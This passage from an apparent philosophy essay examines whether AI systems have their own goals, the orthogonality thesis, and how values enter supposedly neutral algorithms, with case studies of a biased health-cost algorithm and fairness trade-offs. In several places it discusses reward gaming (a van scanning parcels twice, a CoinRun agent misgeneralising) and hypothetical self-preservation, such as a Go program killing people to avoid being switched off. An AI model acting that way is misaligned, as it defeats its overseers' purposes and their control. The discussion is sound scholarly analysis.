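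DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

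Suppose a delivery van learns in this way. It can leave the depot at once, make one delivery for a reward of 1 and run out of fuel. Or it can fill up first, which earns nothing, and then complete a round worth 10. γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and each correction is half the error. The first time the van fills up, the estimate for filling up stays at 0, but the estimate for the round rises to 5. The second time, the error for filling up is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for leaving at once can never exceed 1, so from then on the van chooses to fill up because of what that leads to.

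Butlin requires an agent to produce outputs as a result of learning, and the learning must be sensitive to how one output makes later rewards possible. He says emotions don't seem essential. His test gives some surprising results because it depends on how a system came to behave as it does. A planner that uses a map supplied by its programmer isn't an agent, since it learns nothing. A second network trained to copy DQN's moves from examples wouldn't be an agent either, even if it played identically. DQN itself remains an agent after its engineers switch off its learning. By contrast, the behavioural measure of MacDermott and colleagues would give DQN and the copy the same score.

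### Whose goal does the van have?

It isn't clear whether Butlin's account gives the van a purpose of its own or only describes how the van came to serve the firm's purpose. He claims that there is a standard by which the whole system's behaviour succeeds or fails, but cautions that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that the ends of AI systems come from outside them. In Aristotle's example, a wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. People impose the end of being slept on. Fourie thinks developers and users likewise impose ends on AI systems through design, training and deployment, however much internal feedback the systems have. He contrasts them with an oak, which grows and reproduces by its own nature. So Aristotle's distinction between a thing's own ends and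 imposed ones doesn't require the oak to feel or judge that anything matters.

But the sheepdog shows that an end can be one's own even if somebody else put it there. The van's standard can also conflict with the firm's purpose. Suppose the reward counts scanned parcels, and the van learns to scan the same parcel twice. That meets the standard that shaped its behaviour but fails to serve the firm's purpose. Conflict alone is weak evidence that the aim is the van's own, because a thermostat set to 30 degrees by mistake also works against what its owner wants. Unlike the thermostat's setting, though, the van's habits came from the results of its own earlier actions. That seems enough to say that the aim belongs to the van in some sense, even though the van still has nothing to lose.

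A training history can also leave it unclear what the aim is. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun later behaved as if its aim was to go right. Its history suggests that the aim was to reach the coin, because doing so earned the rewards that shaped its behaviour. If so, the agent missed its own goal each time it ran past the coin. Philosophers have long had the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Selection favoured this behaviour because such things were usually flies, and it is hard to say whether the frog's goal is to catch flies or to catch anything small and dark that moves.

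### Damasio's patients and the Iowa Gambling Task

Feeling might still be necessary in practice, if nothing could choose well without it. Much of the evidence for this comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a man he called Elliot, who had lost part of the front of his brain in surgery to remove a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list sensible solutions to social problems. But he lost his job, then lost his savings in bad business ventures, and he described it all without distress. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour on the arguments for and against two possible dates for his next appointment, looking for a reason to choose one when he could simply have picked either. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

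Damasio's explanation was the somatic marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option that has turned out badly before, the body partly re-creates the bad feeling, which steers her away before she has worked through the consequences. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes, removes this warning.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested such patients with a card game in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994). The game is now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They don't know how many turns they will have. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss:

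| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all the decks and then moved towards C and D. The patients kept returning to A and B.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues also measured how much players sweated, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. The ten healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to reach for one, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. Three of them never could explain it but still chose well. None of the six patients sweated in advance, and three of them went on choosing the bad decks even after working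 out which ones they were.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004). The 1997 experiment had asked players very open questions, such as to tell all they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players detailed questions about each deck, such as how much they expected to win or lose from it. Players who chose well nearly always had enough conscious knowledge to explain their choices, and some had it before they used it. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that conscious knowledge doesn't rule out help from bodily signals. They could also point to the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them.

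Those patients may instead have had trouble reversing a preference. The first eight cards of deck B win $800 in total and the ninth brings a loss of $1,250, so players learn to like the deck and then have to change their minds. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks showed their losses early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players. This result supports the preference explanation and weakens the view that the patients lacked a warning feeling.

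Other results have weakened the hypothesis further. Heims and colleagues (2004) found that people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that disrupts automatic bodily responses such as sweating, played the game normally. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found the hypothesis interesting but not well enough supported. Steingroever and colleagues (2013) found that healthy players in many studies prefer deck B, apparently because its losses are rare, so the patients' choices may be less abnormal than they first appeared. There is good evidence that damage to this part of the brain can ruin a person's everyday decisions, but much weaker evidence that it does so by removing bodily feelings.

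Even if Damasio was right about humans, we can't infer from his patients' choices how something that feels nothing would choose. The patients still had feelings. They sweated after they won or lost, and lacked only the response beforehand. Their brains had also developed to use a part that they then lost, and the trouble this caused them doesn't show that a system built differently would need that part.

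A simple program can do what the patients couldn't. It tries each deck many times, keeps an average of the results and then takes the deck with the highest average. In the long run, the averages will be about −$25 a card for A and B and +$25 for C and D. Somebody has to give the program a ranking in which more money is better, but it doesn't need to dread deck B. Human brains may do some of their ranking through feelings.

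A defender of Damasio could object that the card game has four options, all scored in money, whereas Elliot struggled with ordinary life, which has neither a list of options nor an agreed way to score them. Perhaps only feelings can narrow down choices of that sort. If so, machines without feelings could not make such choices, and engineers can test that more directly by building the machines than neurologists can by studying people with brain damage.

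### Which disagreements are about the word

Each of these conditions for purpose includes different things:

| Condition | Heart | Oak | Infant | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has parts or habits that selection shaped, or is such a part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training counts as selection |
| Has learned to act for later rewards | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maintains itself | Only as part of a body | Yes | Yes | No |
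| Feels how things go | No | Presumably not | Yes | Presumably not |
| Judges its ends to be good | No | No | No | No |

Two people can agree on every entry and still disagree about which row defines "purpose", but that disagreement is only about a word. Butlin and Heylighen come close to this kind of disagreement over reinforcement learning, which both compare with natural selection. Butlin says that the resulting systems have goals, and Heylighen says that AI systems have only preferences acquired from outside, but neither needs to dispute what happens in training. DQN has a purpose if the word covers any aim that belongs to a system because of what it has learned, even if nothing matters to the system. It has none if the word implies a need or a feeling, and further study of its play won't change that.

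Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word the same way. Heylighen thinks that only something with a life to maintain can feel. This is a factual claim about where feelings come from, and it would be false if a machine could have feelings without having needs. Whether anything can handle the choices of ordinary life without feelings is also a question of fact.

A related question is whether a system without needs will protect itself. Heylighen says that nothing in how people select and train AI would give it a desire for power, because such desires come from competing to survive. But Tarsney's argument that survival is useful for most goals applies to any agent with a final goal, whether or not it has needs. The van in the Q-learning example fills its tank after two trips, even though it doesn't need fuel in Jonas's sense and nothing bad happens to it if it stops by the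 roadside.

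## Can an intelligent system pursue a goal that no human values?

The route planner searches as well on the left-turn setting as it does for the shortest route, though nobody at the delivery firm wants a van that keeps turning left. The planner is a simple program, but Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence alone would not lead even a far more intelligent system to drop a pointless goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

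### What "more or less" and "in principle" allow for

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgement about which ends are worth having, or even rationality in the full sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would rather face agony next Tuesday than a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he planned well around his preference, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

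The qualifier "more or less" is needed because a few combinations of intelligence and goal can't exist or can't last. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. For example, a thermostat couldn't aim to keep everyone in an office happy. The goal also has to be connected to the system's decision-making. If a programmer writes "save fuel" in a comment that the planner's code never reads, the planner doesn't have that goal. An intelligent agent that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

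"In principle" means the combinations are logically possible. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects people, even if engineers knew how to build such a system.

### Hume and the replaceable line

One argument for the thesis comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Suppose a van driver believes that a late parcel will spoil a child's birthday. On Hume's view, this belief makes her hurry only if she also wants the child to be happy, or wants something else that depends on it, such as her bonus. If he is right, an AI could learn everything about human life without acquiring any wish to improve it.

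Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, but Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could be true even if that theory is false. An agent might have a standing desire so strong that no belief could override it. Perhaps some beliefs do motivate by themselves, but an agent can have any level of intelligence without acquiring them. Or engineers might build a system so unlike a human mind that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, yet it might still search effectively for ways to reach whatever goal they gave it.

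The route planner supports the thesis more directly, because its objective is a replaceable part. Suppose its search turns up three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Litres of fuel | Left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 58 | 6.1 | 9 |
| Town centre | 64 | 5.2 | 14 |
| Round the estates | 95 | 8.8 | 41 |

The planner chooses the ring road if the scoring line counts minutes, the town centre if it counts fuel, and the estates if it counts left turns. If the programmer improves the search so that it compares many more routes, the planner might find one that takes 55 minutes when the line counts minutes, or one with 47 left turns when it counts left turns. The improvement makes the planner better at whatever the scoring line specifies, but doesn't change the line itself.

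Decision theory also separates intelligence from goals, because expected utility combines an agent's probabilities with its utilities. An agent that learns more about the world improves its probabilities, and one that thinks faster can compare more actions, but neither change affects its utilities.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run it, but Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could also combine superintelligence with almost any goal.

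This argument is harder to apply to a trained neural network, which has no line of code that holds its goal. Changing the network's goal may also change what it can do. But the thesis requires only that at least one workable design exist for each combination of intelligence level and goal, not that engineers can swap the goals of every intelligent system.

### Possible goals and likely goals

We can't infer from the orthogonality thesis which goals AI systems will have, just as we can't infer what people will type from the fact that a typewriter can produce any sequence of letters. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for defending the modest claim about what is possible and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

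The complaint is fair against anyone who does this, but the thesis also supports a more cautious conclusion. Tarsney uses it to argue that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power, so its developers shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying it, that it won't seek the things most agents would find useful. The stock example of a dangerous goal is making as many paperclips as possible, which an AI might achieve by turning everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, takes the danger from superintelligence very seriously but says no one thinks this particular goal is likely.

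Which goals AI systems are likely to have depends on who builds them, and how. Bostrom points out that if the designers are competent, we can predict a system's goal from the one they want it to have. Delivery firms want cheap deliveries, so few of their route planners will ever look for left turns. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That was reasonable in 2012, when it seemed that programmers might have to write the values out. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, and Heylighen thinks the models absorb human values from it along with knowledge.

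### If there are moral facts

A sufficiently intelligent agent might discover that some goals are wrong and give them up. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, grants that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. This is weak evidence about machines, because all those scientists began with human needs and a human upbringing, and their intelligence may have helped them act on concerns they already had.

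The objection also needs more than the existence of moral facts. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists what else must be true:

1. There are objective moral facts (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. Häggström calls this moral cognitivism, though philosophers more often use that name for the view that moral judgements can be true or false.
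3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (moral internalism).

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If someone gives the first condition a 60% chance of being true, and each of the others a 60% chance if those before it are true, the chance that all three hold is 0.6³, or about 22%. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out.

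The third condition is very demanding. A driver who judges that she ought to stop for a stranded motorist may feel some pull to stop and still drive on to finish her round. Many philosophers who think moral judgements motivate would accept this, because they think other motives can be stronger. Dung argues that the objection misunderstands what internalism implies, and the driver's case suggests one way it might.

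Bostrom also replies that even if nobody could fully understand a moral fact without being moved by it, an agent might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. This protects the thesis, but a critic can say that an agent with such a gap isn't fully intelligent. Bostrom and the critic would then be disagreeing about how much the word "intelligence" covers.

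Even if all three of Häggström's conditions hold, a superintelligent AI might still pursue something that hardly anyone wants. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would happen if the true morality required as much pleasure as possible. The AI would have strong moral reasons to turn matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans and other animals keep the Milky Way and the AI converts the other galaxies. So if the objection from moral facts succeeded, it would tie an AI's goals to the moral truth, which may not be what humans value.

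### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI beyond our control would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about ethics. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

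Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for ways to carry out his orders, whereas the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that could threaten humanity would have to think like the general. They imagine a hugely improved Go program that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everybody would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can think of all this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

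Häggström answers that the program could consider that thought but would reject it. To compare two goals, an agent needs a standard, and the program's only standard is how many games it wins. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a million if it switches to nature conservation. By its own standard, it should keep its goal. But suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker switches to conservation. The paperclip maker would then switch, for the sake of paperclips. Yudkowsky's reply to Roko relied on the same point, that anyone who revises their values has to start from the ones they have.

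Yet people do revise their goals on reflection, as Müller and Cannon point out, and they don't seem to do it by judging how well a new goal would serve their current one. Häggström thinks this is because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any.

Petersen offers a more generous explanation, using Scrooge from *A Christmas Carol* as an example. Scrooge seems to replace his final goal of hoarding money with that of spreading good cheer, but we could also say that he always wanted to be happy and was mistaken about how. Either way, he had a vague goal and found a better way to specify it. Petersen thinks an AI could do the same by looking for the version of its goal that fits best with all its other goals and beliefs.

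His example of how this feels from the inside is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen makes up some scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the three weights are 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if they are 3, 3 and 4. Raiffa doesn't start out knowing the right weights. Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because one combination really would be better for them, and that by weighing simple values they learn what a complex value, such as happiness, consists in.

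This kind of reasoning could take an AI far from its original idea of its goal, but it has to start with whatever the AI already wants. Petersen says this could be food or images of paperclips. A machine that began with several different rewards for making paperclips might develop a subtle idea of what a good paperclip is and never come to care about people. He accepts that an intelligent system could apparently value any goal, so he wants engineers to start it with a suitable mixture of simple values.

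Häggström concedes that his own argument is slightly circular. It assumes that an agent's final goal can stay fixed, which would be false if moral facts compelled every intelligent agent to change its goal. At Armstrong's suggestion, he also considers the possibility that only some goals survive reflection, more than the single goal that moral realists hope for but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis implies. Engineers could then choose an AI's initial goals, but would have to find out which goals it has after reflection.

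In *Architectural Wisdom*, the computer scientist Edward Chang (2026) discusses the related objection that a sufficiently intelligent system is already wise. Part of his reply is that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom, but this won't persuade anyone who already rejects the thesis. His evidence is more persuasive. He notes that language models have become much more capable in three years but still flatter their users and make things up.

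Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, so they concede that an instrumentally intelligent system could pursue a goal that nobody values. They warn that such AI, if highly capable, could do great damage if people design or use it badly, but they doubt that it could also be general enough to escape human control.

### Termites, rust and the frame problem

Heylighen argues that an intelligence separated from values couldn't work because of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. A system has to ignore nearly everything that could happen and attend to what is relevant, but it has no time to check whether each possibility is relevant.

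An agent that first built a neutral picture of the world and then worked out how every possible action would affect the supply of paperclips would never finish, because there are too many possible actions. Even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of some 60 turns, allows 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

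Animals avoid this because their values direct their attention. The crack of a twig, for example, alerts them to an enemy. According to Heylighen, language models avoid it because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and plausibility reflects people's values as well as their knowledge. He argues that a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that an AI focused only on one goal couldn't calculate what to do.

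The route planner is a useful test because it pursues a single goal and faces the same explosion of options. A van can visit 60 addresses in 60!, or about 8 × 10⁸¹, different orders. If the planner always goes to the nearest address left, it makes 60 comparisons at the first step, 59 at the second and so on, or 1,830 in total. The route probably won't be the best, but the firm can use it, and the planner can improve it by swapping addresses. On the left-turn setting, the same program can always take the link with the most left turns. Its scoring line determines what it considers next, and it needs no other values.

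Petersen argues that what is relevant to an agent must ultimately depend on that agent's own goals. A paperclip maker has to pay attention to the price of steel and can ignore birdsong. If values have to guide attention, the paperclip maker's own values can do so.

Heylighen would say that a road map is too orderly an example. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, coding and mathematical proof, and that rules of thumb narrow a search, though he says most of them work for only one type of problem. His doubts are about the open world, where a paperclip maker that set out to remove every possible obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, as well as how its remedies affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but adds to the rust.

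Heylighen has shown that exact maximising is intractable in the open world because no computer could find the best plan. This counts against stories in which an AI foresees everything. But an agent can pursue a goal imperfectly. The manager of an ordinary paperclip factory also has to cope with termites and rust, and gets by with fixing whatever goes wrong. Heylighen hasn't shown that an AI couldn't pursue the same goal by approximation. Finding the best plan would also be just as impossible for an AI whose goal was to make everyone happy, so the difficulty isn't specific to goals that nobody values.

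He could reply that the factory manager relies on human common sense, and that AI systems have so far acquired common sense only from human writing, with human values mixed in. This may make it hard in practice to build a capable language model that is indifferent to what people care about. But it would still be possible, because an agent can know what people value without sharing their values, as a con artist does when he uses his victims' hopes to rob them.

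Heylighen also accepts that the values guiding an intelligence needn't be human. He warns that if AI agents could copy themselves, and the copies varied, selection could give them values that conflict with ours, and they might compete with us for electricity.

### What people gave AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games. According to Petersen, it started with only the rules and played against itself for a few hours. It learned that a player who keeps the queen tends to do better, and so came to value the queen above the knights. But it would give up the queen if that led to a win. Petersen therefore says that the queen has instrumental value for AlphaZero and that winning has final value, as long as "value" refers only to how the program processes positions and selects moves.

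AlphaZero skips most of Heylighen's 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. By playing against itself, it learned to judge positions and choose which moves to examine. If a program examines 3 moves instead of 30 at each of ten turns, the number of sequences falls from about 590 trillion to 59,049. So a system can learn what is relevant to its goal without learning it from people, at least in a closed world like chess.

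People supplied the rules and chose winning as the program's goal. If they had reversed the score, the same training would presumably have produced a program that was very good at getting checkmated. They could also have rewarded it for finishing each game with both its knights in corners, a goal that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has ever wanted.

In a more recent case, the robots of Baldassarre and colleagues have more freedom than AlphaZero because they choose which tasks to practise, but their designers still chose what the practice was for.

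The program rewarded for putting its knights in the corners would search, learn and improve just as AlphaZero did, even though nobody values that goal. So an AI system's goals don't have to express something people care about. They may still always have a human origin, since a person would have chosen the reward for the knights, even if only as a demonstration.

However, the link between a system's goal and human values can be very weak. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right came from human values only in the sense that people who wanted it to get the coin set up its training. Nobody could have worked out the habit from what those people wanted.

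## Where do human values enter an algorithm described as neutral?

When the delivery firm's engineer called the planner value-free, the drivers' representative objected that somebody had chosen to count minutes and leave out rest breaks. Such choices are easiest to see in the scoring line, but whoever builds a program has to decide what it should aim at, what to measure, which records to use, how to trade one aim against another, what to forbid and when to act.

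### Choices in a delivery round

Suppose the firm's target is good service. One manager thinks this means delivering parcels early, and another thinks it means delivering them when the customer is in. Either way, the program can't measure good service directly, so the programmer picks a proxy, such as the number of parcels scanned as delivered by noon. A driver can raise that number by leaving parcels on doorsteps in the rain.

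The planner also needs travel times, which it takes from last year's rounds. If the drivers skipped their breaks last year, the planner will schedule the next round without breaks too, even though nobody wrote that rule into the code.

An algorithm that tries to save both time and fuel needs a rate for trading one against the other. Of the routes compared earlier, the ring road takes 58 minutes and 6.1 litres of fuel, while the town centre takes 64 minutes and 5.2 litres. If the score is minutes plus *w* times litres, the routes tie when 58 + 6.1*w* = 64 + 5.2*w*, which makes *w* about 6.7. A firm that counts a litre as worse than 6.7 minutes will send the van through town. The firm could estimate *w* from wages and fuel prices, but these leave out the exhaust that people in the town centre breathe.

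A constraint works differently from a weight. If the programmer adds ten minutes to the score of any route that passes the school at home time, the planner will still choose that route if it saves eleven minutes. If she forbids such routes, the planner will never choose one, however much time it would save. Gabriel points out that many moral theories treat rights like this, as limits that a greater total benefit can't override. He thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that a system guided mainly by optimisation will respect them.

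### When to act

The firm now adds a program that estimates the probability *p* that nobody will be home at an address. If *p* is high enough, the firm keeps the parcel at the depot for the customer to collect. A false alarm means a customer who was at home has to fetch her parcel. A miss means the van drives to an empty house.

Call the costs of these mistakes C_FP (for a false positive) and C_FN (for a false negative). Keeping the parcel has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and sending the van has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Keeping it is therefore better when

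*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

| How the firm counts the two mistakes | Keep the parcel if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.5 |
| A wasted drive is nine times as bad | 0.1 |
| A customer's needless trip is nine times as bad | 0.9 |

Given the same data, an address with a 20% chance of being empty gets its delivery under the first and third policies but not the second. Delivery records can show how often people are out, and receipts can show what a wasted drive costs in fuel, but neither can show how much the firm should care about a customer's lost afternoon. The firm could ask customers what they would pay to avoid the trip. Richer customers would probably offer more, and somebody would have to decide whether that should count.

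### A health algorithm that predicted bills

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can seldom study them closely, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective function.

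The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill. When the researchers simulated closing the gap in illness by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

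The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs well, as its makers had trained it to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, for reasons that may include worse access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore underestimated their need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is reliable and easy to measure.

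To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs in the same way, each to predict something different. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients whom each program placed in the top 3% for risk:

| What the program predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
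|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

One could defend any of these targets, but the last selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same inputs and training method but changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

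New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, Impact Pro. They demanded that the company show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In its reply, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company welcomed the finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost" and said that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered more than the score. The model did predict cost well, but the regulators were objecting to the use of cost.

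Researchers have since used the case to test ways of catching such errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method that can identify the least biased of the three targets from the records of only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also examines the choice of inputs. An input can help predict the proxy without helping predict need. For example, living near a hospital might raise someone's bills without making them sicker. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), an interview that stressed that the context around data determines how useful and fair an AI system is.

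### Two districts and one score

Even with the right target, a builder may have to choose between definitions of fairness. Suppose the parcel program gives every address a score of either 0.7 or 0.2. The scores are calibrated, meaning that in each of the two districts the firm serves, 70% of addresses scored 0.7 are empty and 20% of those scored 0.2 are empty. The firm keeps the parcel if the score is above 0.5.

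| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 100 | 100 |
| Empty | 50 | 30 |
| Scored 0.7 | 60, of which 42 empty | 20, of which 14 empty |
| Scored 0.2 | 40, of which 8 empty | 80, of which 16 empty |
| Occupied homes refused a delivery | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Empty homes the van visits | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

A score means the same thing in each district, but a customer waiting at home in Hillside is four times as likely to have to fetch her parcel.

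Better programming won't remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration in both groups, the same average score *x* for people in the negative class (here, occupied homes) and the same average score *y* for those in the positive class (empty homes). Calibration makes the total of the scores in a district equal to its number of empty homes. If a fraction *b* of homes are empty, then

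(1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*.

For Hillside, where *b* is 0.5, this gives *x* + *y* = 1. For Riverside, where *b* is 0.3, it gives 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The only solution to both is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the program would have to predict with certainty which homes were empty. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants who did not reoffend. Its maker replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both could be right, as in Hillside and Riverside. The mathematics shows that a builder can't satisfy everybody, so the builder has to decide whom to disappoint on other grounds. Goodman's suggestion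 that some definitions of fairness are on a par would explain why that choice is hard.

### Belt buckles and rat livers

Philosophers of science debated where to set thresholds long before the debate reached algorithms. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. If passing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, throwing the drug away does less expected harm once the probability of poison exceeds 0.001.

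The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that it also affects earlier stages of research, including how scientists describe their data. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides in different years disagreed about how many showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks leaving people exposed.

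Douglas also argues that values can help settle how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. A chemical company's wish that dioxin were harmless is no reason to believe it is harmless. Similarly, what the firm cares about affects the parcel program's threshold, but not whether a house is empty.

Felicitas Kraemer, Kees van Overveld and Martin Peterson applied this kind of argument to software in *Is There an Ethics of Algorithms?* (2011). They call an algorithm value-laden if people with different values would have a rational reason to design it differently. Their main example is software that analyses medical images and needs a threshold for counting a cell as diseased. A designer who worries more about missing disease than about needless treatment has a reason to set the threshold lower.

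In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023), Gabbrielle Johnson argues that values enter machine learning through the way programs generalise, as well as through biased data and what people do with the results. Any program that generalises from past cases goes beyond its evidence, so its designers need some standard for preferring one generalisation to another, and she thinks such standards involve values. She treats the dispute over programs like COMPAS as a new version of Rudner's argument.

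### Leaving the costs to the user

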